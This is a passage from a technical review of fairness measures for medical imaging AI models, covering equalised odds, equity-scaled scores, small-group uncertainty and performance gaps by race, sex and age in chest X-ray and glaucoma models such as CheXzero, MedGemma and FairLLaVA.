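The underdiagnosis gap and the equal opportunity gap are always the same size, because sensitivity is 100% minus the false-negative rate. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines a stricter criterion, equalised odds, under which the model's output must not depend on the group among patients with the same true condition, whether sick or healthy. This means measuring two differences between groups, one among sick patients and one among healthy patients. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which compares 20 models on 17 collections of medical images, reduces them to one number by taking the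 average, which would be 11 points here. Another common version takes the larger difference, which would be 12.

The model has higher accuracy and a higher F1 (0.70 against 0.63) in group B because most patients are healthy and it raises fewer false alarms in that group. But it is twice as likely to miss disease in a sick patient from group B. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same pattern in real X-rays, where the groups with more missed diagnoses also had fewer false alarms. A study that reports only accuracy or F1 by group can therefore identify the wrong group as disadvantaged, at least if a missed disease is worse than a false alarm.

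Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, prefer the accuracy gap. They argue that doctors and patients understand it easily, and that accuracy can differ widely between groups even when equalised odds holds. Their example is wrong. It gives two groups accuracies of 70% and 90%, both with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, but those rates give an accuracy of 80% whatever the disease rate. Their general point is still right, because accuracy can change with the disease rate even when the error rates stay the same. But this dependence on the disease rate seems to count more against the accuracy gap than for it.

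Many glaucoma papers also report demographic parity, the difference between groups in the share of patients the model flags (37% in group A and 26% in group B). Jin and colleagues treat this measure as optional because glaucoma rates differ between men and women. Even a perfect model would flag a larger share of patients in a group where the disease is more common.

### Why equalised odds and predictive parity conflict

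A doctor might reasonably want equal error rates and also want a positive result to mean the same thing for every patient. When disease rates differ, a model can't in general provide both. If p is the share of a group that is sick, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

A model that has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in two patient groups satisfies equalised odds, but its precision, the share of positive results that are correct, can still differ between them. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients. If 300 patients in the first group are sick, the model flags 240 of them and 70 healthy patients, so its precision is 240/310, or 77%. If only 100 are sick in the second group, it flags 80 of them and 90 healthy patients, so its precision is 80/170, or 47%.

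Solving the equation for the false-positive rate, with v for precision, gives

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

If positive predictive value (v) and sensitivity (s) are the same in both groups but prevalence (p) is not, the false positive rate (f) has to differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relationship to explain a dispute over COMPAS, an American score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity between Black and white defendants but had unequal error rates. The paper's shorter 2016 version gives reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data.

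*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem that both criteria can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of the outcome. Medical models are never perfect, and disease rates often differ by age, sex and race.

Equal opportunity alone is compatible with predictive parity, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, but only if the false-positive rates differ. The model could flag only about 23 of the 900 healthy patients in the second group if it were to reach 77% precision there while still finding 80 of the 100 sick ones. The false-positive rate in that group would then be 2.6%, compared with 10% in the first. This may be acceptable for screening, since the groups would differ in their rate of false alarms, not of missed disease.

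Fairness measures can also give conflicting results for medical models when those results are far from this mathematical limit. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared standard reinforcement learning with a training method meant to narrow gaps between patient groups. For QoQ-Med3, the new method gave a smaller gap in sensitivity (5.5 points, against 10.4 with standard reinforcement learning) but a larger gap in precision (22.7 against 16.6). For MedGemma 4B, it gave a precision gap about half as large (11.7 against 22.4) and almost the same sensitivity gap (6.7 against 6.5).

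Error rates also depend on how difficult a group's cases are. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that error rates and AUROC both reflect how risk is spread within a group, so they can differ between groups even when predictions rest on good information. If patients in one group tend to come to hospital earlier, with smaller effusions, radiologists and models will both miss more of that group's effusions. The missed diagnoses still harm patients, but the gap in error rates doesn't prove that the model is worse at reading that group's X-rays.

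### Comparing more than two groups

With three or more groups, researchers need a way to summarise the differences. Write M₁ to M_G for the score of each of G groups on some measure, and M̄ for the average of those scores. The usual summaries are

largest gap: Δ = max M_g − min M_g

standard deviation: σ = √( Σ (M_g − M̄)² / G )

worst-off group: min M_g (or the maximum, for a measure such as the false-negative rate where lower is better)

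In this field, "fairness gap" usually means the largest gap between any two patient groups. The table compares the sensitivity of three hypothetical models in five groups.

| Sensitivity in the five groups (%) | Largest gap | Standard deviation | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 90, 80 | 10 | 4.0 | 80 |
| 90, 90, 80, 80, 80 | 10 | 4.9 | 80 |
| 75, 75, 75, 75, 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 |

The largest gap depends only on the best and worst groups, so it can't separate the first two models. The standard deviation can, but it is harder to interpret, and with only two groups it is half the gap. The third model looks perfectly fair on both measures, although every group would be better off with either of the others. Only the score of the worst-off group reveals this. A developer also can't improve that score by making the model worse for everyone else, a practice known as levelling down.

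These measures also conflict in practice. *FairEnc* compares FairCLIP with a later variant, Robust FairCLIP. The variant reduced the equalised-odds difference between racial groups from 13.8 to 7.8 points, but the AUROC for Black patients, the worst-off group, fell from 73.4% to 73.0%. That drop is much smaller than the variation between training runs, so the variant seems to have spread its errors more evenly without ranking Black patients any better.

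The measured gap also depends on how researchers group patients. Jin and colleagues divide patients into white and non-white, whereas the report-writing study *FairLLaVA* uses five racial categories. If a model missed 10% of sick white patients, 10% of sick Asian patients and 20% of sick Black patients, the largest gap would be 10 points. If there were equal numbers of sick Asian and Black patients, merging the two groups would reduce the gap to 5 points.

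### How uncertain a small group's result is

If a model misses a share m of n sick patients, the 95% interval around that share is roughly

m ± 1.96 × √( m × (1 − m) / n )

If a model misses the disease in 8 of 40 sick patients, its miss rate is 20%, plus or minus about 12 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 32%. If the comparison group has 1,000 sick patients and a miss rate of 10%, the gap between the groups is 10 points, but its interval runs from about −2 to 22 points, which includes zero. To halve the interval around the smaller group's miss rate, researchers need four times as many sick patients from that group, and to narrow it to plus or minus 3 points they need nearly 700.

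When patient groups are small, a study that compares more of them will tend to report a larger maximum gap, even if the model is no less fair. This gap is the difference between the two most extreme results, which chance pushes further apart as groups are added. If each group has 40 sick patients and the model's true miss rate is 20% in every group, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 7 percentage points with two groups and about 15 with five.

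A reduction in the accuracy gap between groups can depend on only a few patients' results. Gu, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a general vision-language model to detect glaucoma and report that weighting small groups more heavily reduced the gap from 3.80 to 1.17 percentage points, or by 69%. The largest gap was between Hispanic patients, for whom the model was most accurate, and patients of unknown ethnicity. The published percentages correspond to 76 Hispanic patients in the test set, of whom the standard model classified 43 correctly and the reweighted model 41. Accuracy for patients of unknown ethnicity did not change, so the gap narrowed only because the reweighted model misclassified two more Hispanic patients. Overall accuracy was about 53% on a yes-or-no question, so the model was barely better than guessing for any group.

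The formula above accounts only for chance in which patients are in the test set. Retraining the same model can also change the result, because training involves random choices. *FairEnc* reports that FairCLIP's AUROC for one small language group was 73.0%, with a spread of 6.6 points between runs. Gu, Liu and colleagues trained each model once, so their results don't show this variation.

### Gaps in written reports

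A written report has no single yes-or-no answer that researchers can mark right or wrong. They can use software to extract disease labels from reports and calculate false-negative rates, but these rates miss the same errors as CheXpert-label F1. *FairLLaVA* (Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a training method for report-writing models, argues that fairness tests should cover the entire text, because leaving out an important finding can do as much harm as inventing one. It averages the BLEU, RadGraph F1 or GREEN scores of each group's reports and takes the difference between the best and worst groups' averages.

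Weaknesses in the text measures also affect gaps of this kind. Mehda and colleagues cite a benchmark in which measures of word overlap, such as BLEU, could move in the opposite direction from judgements of clinical quality. A BLEU gap may therefore reflect differences in how radiologists worded the original reports. The mix of patients can also affect the gap. The radiologist who reviewed MedGemma's reports was more satisfied with those on normal X-rays, so a group with more healthy patients could score higher even if the model read everyone's X-rays equally well.

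Bhosale and colleagues try to separate the effect of race from those of age and sex by comparing racial groups only among patients of the same age band and sex. This changes which model looks fairer. Across all patients, the racial gap in GREEN is 9.97 points for FairLLaVA and 8.02 for LLaVA-Rad. Within the same age band and sex, it is 4.78 for FairLLaVA and 6.30 for LLaVA-Rad. The second comparison better isolates the effect of race, but it divides groups that are already small. The whole test set contains only 51 reports on Hispanic patients and 77 on Asian patients.

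In the same study, a weak model appeared fair. Qwen2.5-7B, a general vision-language model, had the smallest racial gap in GREEN of all the models tested, at 1.88 points, but its overall GREEN score was only 16.10, compared with 34.32 for FairLLaVA. If a model writes poor reports for everybody, there is little room for a large gap. Bhosale and colleagues therefore warn against judging a model by its gap alone.

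### The equity-scaled score depends on its units

Their solution is an equity-scaled score, which combines overall performance and the gap in one number:

equity-scaled score = overall score / (1 + Δ)

The formula divides a model's overall score by 1 plus the gap between groups, so a model with no gap keeps its full score and a larger gap lowers it. However, the result depends on whether a gap of two percentage points is entered as 2 or as 0.02. *FairLLaVA* uses 2. For race, Qwen2.5-7B scores 16.10 / (1 + 1.88) = 5.59, and the FairLLaVA model scores 34.32 / (1 + 9.97) = 3.13, which the paper prints as 3.11. Qwen2.5-7B therefore ranks well ahead, although its overall score is less than half of FairLLaVA's.

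We recalculated the last column below from the overall scores and raw gaps in the paper's supplement, with every percentage written as a fraction.

| Model | Overall GREEN | Racial gap | Equity-scaled score in the paper | Recalculated with fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.10 | 1.88 | 5.59 | 0.158 |
| MedGemma 4B | 20.02 | 2.96 | 5.05 | 0.194 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.82 | 8.02 | 3.97 | 0.332 |
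| FairLLaVA | 34.32 | 9.97 | 3.11 | 0.312 |

With only the units changed, FairLLaVA scores about twice as high as Qwen2.5-7B on the same reports. LLaVA-Rad, which had no special fairness training, beats FairLLaVA on this measure in either unit. Bhosale and colleagues attribute the good scores of some general models to poor overall performance combined with small gaps, but the small gaps outweigh the poor performance only because the measure uses percentage points.

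When the equity-scaled score is calculated in percentage points, a one-point gap halves it. A model with an overall score of 80 and a gap of 3 gets the same result as a model that scores 20 for every group. Fractions have the opposite weakness, because the same one-point gap lowers the score by only about 1%. A model with an overall score of 0.90 and a gap of 0.20 gets 0.75, which beats a model that scores 0.74 for every group. The choice of unit therefore determines how much overall performance can be traded for a smaller gap, and neither unit has a medical justification for the trade-off it sets. The overall score, the gap and the worst-off group's score, each with its interval, are more informative than the combined number. Bhosale and colleagues found wide intervals around their equity-scaled scores when they repeatedly resampled the test data.

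Papers also differ in what they add to the 1 in the formula. *FairSeg* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) adds up how far each group's score is from the overall score. One of its models outlines the rim of the optic nerve in retinal images and is scored on how well its outlines overlap with the correct ones. It scores 0.829 overall, 0.789 for Asian patients, 0.776 for Black patients and 0.844 for white patients. The table shows the values that different versions of the formula give for these results. Only the first value comes from the paper.

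| Quantity added to 1 | Equity-scaled score |
|---|---|
| Sum of the groups' distances from the overall score, as fractions | 0.748 |
| Largest gap, as a fraction | 0.776 |
| Standard deviation, as a fraction | 0.805 |
| Largest gap, in percentage points | 10.5 out of 100 |

Tian and colleagues rejected the standard deviation because it changed the overall score too little to distinguish between methods. A drawback of their version is that the sum tends to grow with the number of groups. *Fair-MoE* (2025) uses the same sum for AUROC. *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula with a minus sign instead of a plus, which would reward larger differences. The paper's results fit the plus sign, so the minus looks like a misprint, but anyone who copied the formula would get wrong scores.

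Jin and colleagues use the standard deviation between groups. Dai and colleagues do the same in *EQPO*, dividing performance by one plus the standard deviation, expressed as a fraction. QoQ-Med3 trained with EQPO has an accuracy of 78.66% and a standard deviation of 4.53 points, so its score is 78.66 / 1.0453 = 75.25. One reported score does not match the formula. For MedGemma trained with a rival method, Group DRO, an F1 of 0.327 and a standard deviation of 0.045 give 0.313, but the paper reports 0.301. A score of 0.313 would put Group DRO slightly ahead of EQPO, which scores 0.310.

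*EQPO* and *FairLLaVA* both report equity-scaled scores, but the two papers' scores are not comparable. The score depends on the unit used for the standard deviation. Dai and colleagues' 75.25 would have been 14.2 if they had entered the standard deviation in percentage points.

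## Gaps found in models that match images to text

A matching model gives every image a score, so researchers can check how well it ranks the patients in each group and how many sick patients it misses at a given threshold. Most studies have used chest X-rays. The most detailed is Yang and colleagues' study of CheXzero, published in *Science Advances* in March 2025, which used five image collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

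### CheXzero compared with three radiologists

Three board-certified radiologists read 666 CheXpert images that CheXzero also scored. CheXzero detected disease about as well as the radiologists or better. Its AUROC was 0.938 for pleural effusion, 0.919 for lung opacity and 0.917 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central part of the chest that contains the heart.

The team then compared miss rates between women and men, between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, between Black and white patients, and between Black women and white men. CheXzero had larger gaps than the radiologists on average, especially between Black women and white men. The team also reports larger gaps for the model on 5,323 Vietnamese images. A second matching model, KAD, also had gaps by sex, age and race on MIMIC-CXR, where there were no radiologists' readings for comparison.

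Part of the difference between CheXzero and the radiologists may come from their thresholds for reporting a finding. CheXzero used the threshold with the highest Youden's J on validation data, while each radiologist decided individually how much evidence was enough. A reader who misses 5% of sick patients overall has less room for a large gap in miss rates between patient groups than one who misses 25%, even if both distinguish sick from healthy patients equally well.

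### P values too small for 666 images

The paper reports very small P values for these comparisons. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, P is about 10⁻¹³¹ for the sex gap and 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the gap between Black women and white men. A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference.

The team used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in another. With a sample of 666 images, this test can't produce a P value of 10⁻²⁰⁶. The smallest possible exact P value is about 10⁻¹⁹⁹, which would require two sets of 333 images in which every value in one set was higher than every value in the other.

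The likely explanation is that the test compared bootstrap resamples instead of patients. Yang and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by making 1,000 resamples, each with 666 images drawn at random from the original 666, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap in each one. If they then treated the 1,000 recalculated gaps as separate observations, drawing more resamples would make the P value smaller without adding any patients.

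Suppose the model has a gap of 15 points and the radiologists have a gap of 5, each with a standard error of 8 points. The difference of 10 points has a standard error of about 11, so P is roughly 0.19, which is weak evidence. A rank-sum test on 1,000 resamples of each gap would give a P of about 10⁻¹²⁸.

The same calculation can be run backwards from the P values. If the team compared 1,000 resampled gaps for the model with 1,000 for the radiologists, a P value of 10⁻¹³¹ means that the model's gap was larger in about 81% of random pairs, and 10⁻²⁰⁶ means about 90%. These percentages correspond to ordinary one-sided P values of about 0.19 and 0.10, though a paired test might give somewhat different values because the model and the radiologists read the same images. CheXzero's gaps may well be larger than the radiologists', but these P values are not strong evidence that they are.

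The comparison with the smallest P value also has the least data. If Black patients and women make up the same shares of the test set as of all of CheXpert, only about 15 of the 666 images show Black women. If five of those 15 had the condition, one more missed case would raise the miss rate by 20 percentage points.

### Larger gaps by age than by sex or race

The study's results on MIMIC-CXR are based on far more images. The rate at which CheXzero labeled sick patients "no finding" was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. The collection has 25,350 images of the younger women and 29,209 of the older ones, so chance can't explain a gap of that size. But these counts cover the whole collection, and CheXzero was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the figures may include training images. The labels were also generated by software.

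CheXzero gave fewer false alarms in the groups where it missed more disease, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found with older classifiers. This pattern suggests that CheXzero gives higher "no finding" scores overall in some groups. It may or may not also be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in those groups.

The PadChest analysis covered 48 findings that each appeared in more than 100 images and that CheXzero detected with an AUROC of at least 0.7. The gap between women and men was above 5 points for 31 of them, but many of these gaps could be due to chance. If a finding had 100 images, split evenly between the sexes, and the true miss rate was 25% for both, chance alone would produce a gap above 5 points 56% of the time. With 400 images, it would still do so about 25% of the time.

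The largest sex gap was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. Its published 95% interval, 22.5 to 26.0, is far too narrow for a finding with only 102 images. The interval should extend about 18 points either side, so the true gap could plausibly be from 6 to 42 points.

The evidence for age gaps is much stronger. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was above 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings. If each finding had 100 images with the collection's usual mix of ages, chance would produce a gap that large for only about a quarter of the findings.

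One finding, a tracheostomy tube (a breathing tube through the neck), had an age gap of 100%, so CheXzero must have missed the tube in every image from one age group and detected it in every image from the other. A result this extreme usually means that one group is tiny. The finding appears in 163 images across all ages, and patients aged 18 to 40 account for about 9% of PadChest, so perhaps 14 of those images come from that age group. Patients with such a tube often have many X-rays, so the 14 images could come from two or three people. The tube is also a device rather than a disease, so missing it is different from calling a sick patient healthy.

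### How well the model's vectors predict race

Yang and colleagues also tested whether CheXzero's image vectors contain demographic information. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each patient's sex, age band and race from the vectors. On 480 MIMIC-CXR images, with equal numbers from each group, the probe's AUROC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience judged the same images. They were fairly good at identifying sex, much worse at age, and barely better than chance at race.

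The comparison favours the probe because it learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no training in the task. The published interval for race, 0.77 to 0.78, also looks too narrow, since a sample of 480 patients, 120 of them Black, would normally give about 0.73 to 0.83. The main result is still clear, because even 0.73 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The team suggests that this information might cause the gaps in diagnosis. The probe can't show this, because a model may store information without using it to detect disease. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Rad-DINO, an encoder trained on images alone. Features from its early layers predicted race least well (AUROC 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.95 for the late layers), yet classifiers built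 on them had some of the largest performance gaps.

### A supervised classifier for comparison

Yang and colleagues warn about vision-language models, but their comparison of CheXzero with a DenseNet, a standard image classifier that learns from disease labels, gave mixed results. The two were almost equally good at recognising "no finding" on MIMIC-CXR, with AUROCs of 0.85 for CheXzero and 0.84 for the DenseNet. CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups on that collection for every attribute and task, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the four outside collections.

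Learning from reports instead of labels therefore doesn't seem to make a model less fair in general. A hospital has more reason to worry about the results on outside data, because its own patients usually won't be in the training data either.

The team also tried naming the patient's group in the prompt, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". This reduced the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

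### Six matching models on the same X-rays

Comparing several models can show whether one model's gaps are typical. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, evaluated six image-text matching models, including CheXzero, on 8,950 MIMIC-CXR test images and six conditions. They compared each image with two phrases, such as "Chest Pneumonia" and "Chest No Findings". They also trained probes, and the table gives results for one of these, a small neural network with one hidden layer.

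| Model | Mean AUROC for disease | Probe AUROC, sex | Probe AUROC, race | Probe AUROC, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| BioViL-T | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| BioViL | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The models' performance differed between age groups, while differences by sex and race were mostly small. The exception was Asian patients, on whom some models did much better and others much worse. These results were very uncertain because few Asian patients had each condition. Results for patients aged 18 to 25 were also very uncertain. CXR-CLIP detected disease barely better than chance, perhaps partly because the phrases did not suit it, but its vectors predicted race as well as any other model's.

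These results appear to conflict with the race and sex gaps that Yang and colleagues found, but Sourget and colleagues used AUROC and a related measure of ranking, whereas Yang and colleagues counted errors at a threshold.

Sourget and colleagues also tested whether the models rely on chest drains to recognise a pneumothorax. Using NIH images, they compared performance when all the pneumothorax patients had a drain and when none did. They measured it by an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains. According to the paper's abstract, all six did, but the results section excludes CXR-CLIP, which was no better than guessing at pneumothorax on the MIMIC-CXR images. Matching models thus still have the problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described in older classifiers in 2020, and it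 affects untreated patients of every age, sex and race.

Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025) found a large sex gap in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*. They fine-tuned several models on NIH images with equal numbers of younger and older men and women. The most accurate model, a version of MedCLIP, had an average F1 of 71.1% for men under 60 and 52.0% for women under 60. GLoRIA, a less accurate model, scored between 47.1% and 50.9% for all four groups. But the test set had only about 60 images per group, or ten per disease, so another sample could easily change how the models rank on fairness.

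### Similar ranking but different false alarms

A much larger study supports the idea that the choice of measure explains much of the disagreement over race and sex. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on each of nine public image encoders for each of 13 chest X-ray findings, 117 classifiers in all. Three of the encoders (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and BiomedCLIP) came from models that match images to text, and the other six had learned from images alone. Each classifier used the same decision threshold for every patient.

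The team estimated the gap between the best and worst groups that chance alone would produce. They resampled patients with all their images, because several X-rays of one person are not independent. The table shows the gaps between racial groups within each hospital.

| Measure and hospital | Median gap | Gap expected by chance | Classifiers with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
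| AUROC, CheXpert | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |
| False-positive rate, MIMIC-CXR | 11.8 points | 3.8 points | 107 of 117 |
| False-positive rate, CheXpert | 5.9 points | 2.9 points | 54 of 117 |

As far as the data showed, the classifiers ranked patients about equally well in each racial group (as measured by AUROC), but their false-positive rates differed between groups. This happens when one group's scores are higher overall. The racial group with the lowest false-positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, so a low false-positive rate was not simply an advantage. Results for sex were similar. AUROC differed significantly between the sexes only on PadChest, for 8 of 54 classifiers, while the false-positive rate differed significantly for most classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and PadChest and for none on the NIH images.

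These results don't confirm that the models miss more disease in Black patients. No racial gap in sensitivity was significant within either hospital, perhaps because far fewer images show a given finding than lack it. The AUROC test also had limited power, since a gap on MIMIC-CXR typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of classifiers tested. The 117 classifiers were tested on the same patients, so their results are not independent.

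Pooling data from two hospitals can create a gap between patient groups that is absent at each hospital. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the chest X-rays, the racial gap in AUROC became significant in 40 classifiers. All the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian ones from CheXpert, so comparing racial groups in the pooled data partly meant comparing the two hospitals.

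By contrast, age groups within hospitals differed significantly in AUROC for 64 of the 117 classifiers and in false-positive rate for 116. This agrees with the findings of Yang and colleagues and of Sourget and colleagues. The differences in AUROC mean that a separate threshold for each age group would not remove the whole difference.

In this study, the false-positive gap expected by chance was typically about twice as large when the team resampled patients as when they treated every image as independent. Intervals in earlier papers may therefore be too narrow if they were calculated as though every image were independent.

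### Earlier evidence from other chest X-ray encoders

An earlier paper, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2023), examined an image-only encoder that Google had trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. The encoder learned to separate normal from abnormal X-rays using labels that software had extracted from reports. The team trained three classifiers on the encoder's vectors and tested them on 38,240 CheXpert images, resampled to balance race, age and disease rates.

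Youden's J for "no finding" was 6.8 to 7.8% lower for women than each classifier's average across groups. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These differences are relative, so an 11% drop from an average J of 0.60 would bring it to about 0.53. A DenseNet pretrained on everyday images and then fine-tuned on CheXpert had smaller gaps and performed better overall. It had an advantage, though, because fine-tuning could adapt its image features to that hospital's X-rays, while Google's encoder stayed fixed.

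Later evidence makes it less likely that this encoder was unusual. Lotfinia and colleagues found differences in false alarms with every kind of encoder they tried, including an untrained one with random weights.

*Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a 2025 conference abstract by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, compares three encoders on 1.3 million chest X-rays. Rad-DINO is image-only, the second encoder comes from CheXagent, a generative model trained with text, and the third is identified only as "Google". The researchers trained a classifier on each encoder's vectors to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, and tried a simpler method that compares each image with typical examples. With both methods, gaps were largest between age groups, at up to 27.8 points in the rate of missed abnormalities and 29.8 points in the rate of false alarms. CheXagent had the highest AUROC on frontal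 X-rays (0.968) and the smallest average gaps. The abstract gives no confidence intervals or group sizes, so it adds only modest support to the evidence on age.

### Glaucoma in Harvard's retinal images

Outside chest X-rays, matching models are most often tested on detecting glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Harvard-FairVLMed contains retinal images and clinical notes from 10,000 patients, with 2,000 reserved for testing. *FairEnc* reports how well CLIP detects glaucoma in these images, as a baseline for methods meant to narrow gaps. The paper gives the spread of results over three runs, so CLIP had presumably trained further on the collection's images and notes. The table shows CLIP's AUROC in percent, first when it compared each image with phrases and then with a simple classifier trained on its image vectors.

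| Group | Comparing phrases | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73.4 | 74.9 |
| Black | 70.2 | 73.3 |
| White | 67.0 | 74.7 |
| Women | 65.4 | 71.3 |
| Men | 72.3 | 76.5 |
| Non-Hispanic | 68.7 | 74.0 |
| Hispanic | 62.2 | 64.4 |
| English-speaking | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Spanish-speaking | 56.3 | 69.8 |
| Other language | 59.2 | 61.1 |

White patients had the lowest AUROC of the three racial groups when CLIP compared phrases, but that gap almost disappeared with the trained classifier. The sex gap was more stable, at 6.9 points with phrases and 5.2 with the classifier. If about half the patients of each sex have glaucoma, 6.9 points is roughly three times the standard error, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

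The largest differences are between language groups and between ethnic groups, where the data are weakest. According to Bakker and colleagues, 95.8% of the patients are non-Hispanic and 97.3% prefer English. At those rates, the test set has about 84 Hispanic patients and 54 who prefer another language. If 30 of those 54 speak Spanish and half of those 30 have glaucoma, an AUROC of 56% has a confidence interval of about plus or minus 21 points.

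Other results on the same collection confirm that estimates for these small groups are unstable. Luo and colleagues, who introduced the collection in 2024, concluded that CLIP favoured Spanish speakers, but this group has the lowest AUROC in the phrase-comparison results above. Bakker and colleagues repeated the work and confirmed that CLIP performs differently across groups when it compares phrases, but found only weak evidence of this with trained classifiers.

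The direction of the sex gap also depends on the patients and the type of image. *FairEnc* includes a second collection of 1,158 colour retinal photographs from 656 patients in Egypt. On these photographs, a classifier trained on CLIP's vectors had an AUROC of 76.0% for women and 72.9% for men, the reverse of the Harvard gap. Its AUROC was 81.0% for patients under 30, 71.0% for those aged 30 to 60 and 71.8% for those over 60.

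Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP 2, on 3,000 patients from Harvard-FairVision, another of Harvard's retinal collections. They found no significant gap by race, ethnicity or sex on any measure, although the study could have missed a racial gap in AUROC of up to about 0.08. Age groups differed significantly with all eight encoders, and the median gap in false-positive rate was 42 percentage points.

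## Gaps found in models that write answers and reports

Researchers can set a threshold on a matching model's scores and count the missed diagnoses in each patient group. Generative models return text instead of scores, so most studies compare average report quality, or the share of correct answers, between groups.

### MedGemma's chest X-ray reports

Bhosale and colleagues used both image-accepting sizes of the first MedGemma, without fine-tuning, to write reports for chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest. They tested several rival models on the same images. They compared five racial groups (in MIMIC-CXR only), three age bands and two sexes. The table gives GREEN scores out of 100 and the gap in points between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups.

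| Model | MIMIC-CXR overall | Race gap | Age gap | Sex gap | PadChest overall | Age gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 20.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 22.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 1.5 | 12.7 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 35.8 | 8.0 | 16.9 | 2.3 | 39.8 | 31.5 | 4.8 |

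MedGemma has smaller absolute gaps than LLaVA-Rad throughout, but its reports also score much lower. The racial gap on MIMIC-CXR is 15% of the overall score for MedGemma 4B and 22% for LLaVA-Rad. With RadGraph F1, MedGemma has the larger relative gap, at 45% of its overall score (4.70 of 10.54), compared with 21% for LLaVA-Rad (6.20 of 29.80).

Chance could explain MedGemma's racial gaps. The test set has about 2,000 reports: 1,381 on White patients, 427 on Black patients, 77 on Asian patients, 51 on Hispanic patients and the rest in a fifth group. If individual reports' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, groups of these sizes would show an average gap of about 4.5 points even if the model were equally good for all of them. LLaVA-Rad's gap of 8 points is harder to attribute to chance, although its scores probably vary more between reports.

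The age gaps are larger than the racial gaps for every model in the table. LLaVA-Rad's age gap on MIMIC-CXR hardly changes, from 16.9 to 17.3 points, among patients of the same race and sex. CheXagent's overall and equity-scaled scores on PadChest imply an age gap of about 22 points, as large as its overall score of 21.9. Part of the age gap may come from harder cases, because older patients tend to have more abnormal X-rays, and a report with many findings gives a model more chances to leave one out.

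White patients are the largest racial group in MIMIC-CXR, but no model wrote its best reports for them. Reports on Black patients almost always scored highest, even though the training data contains less than half as many images of Black patients as of White patients. Patients over 65 are the largest age group in PadChest, and their reports never scored highest either. These results are compatible with the finding that CheXzero underdiagnosed Black patients, because a model's reports on a group can match the original reports well on average while the model still misses serious disease more often in that group.

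Bhosale and colleagues also paired each patient with someone from another group who had the same disease labels and a similar X-ray. LLaVA-Rad's sex gap in GREEN was 2.3 points between group averages but 21.6 points between paired patients. Some or all of this increase may come from variation between individual reports rather than from sex. If the calculation ignores the direction of each pair's difference, that variation would produce a large number even for pairs of women. Pairs from within the same group, the missing baseline, would show how large that number is.

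### Why MedGemma scores lower here than in Google's tests

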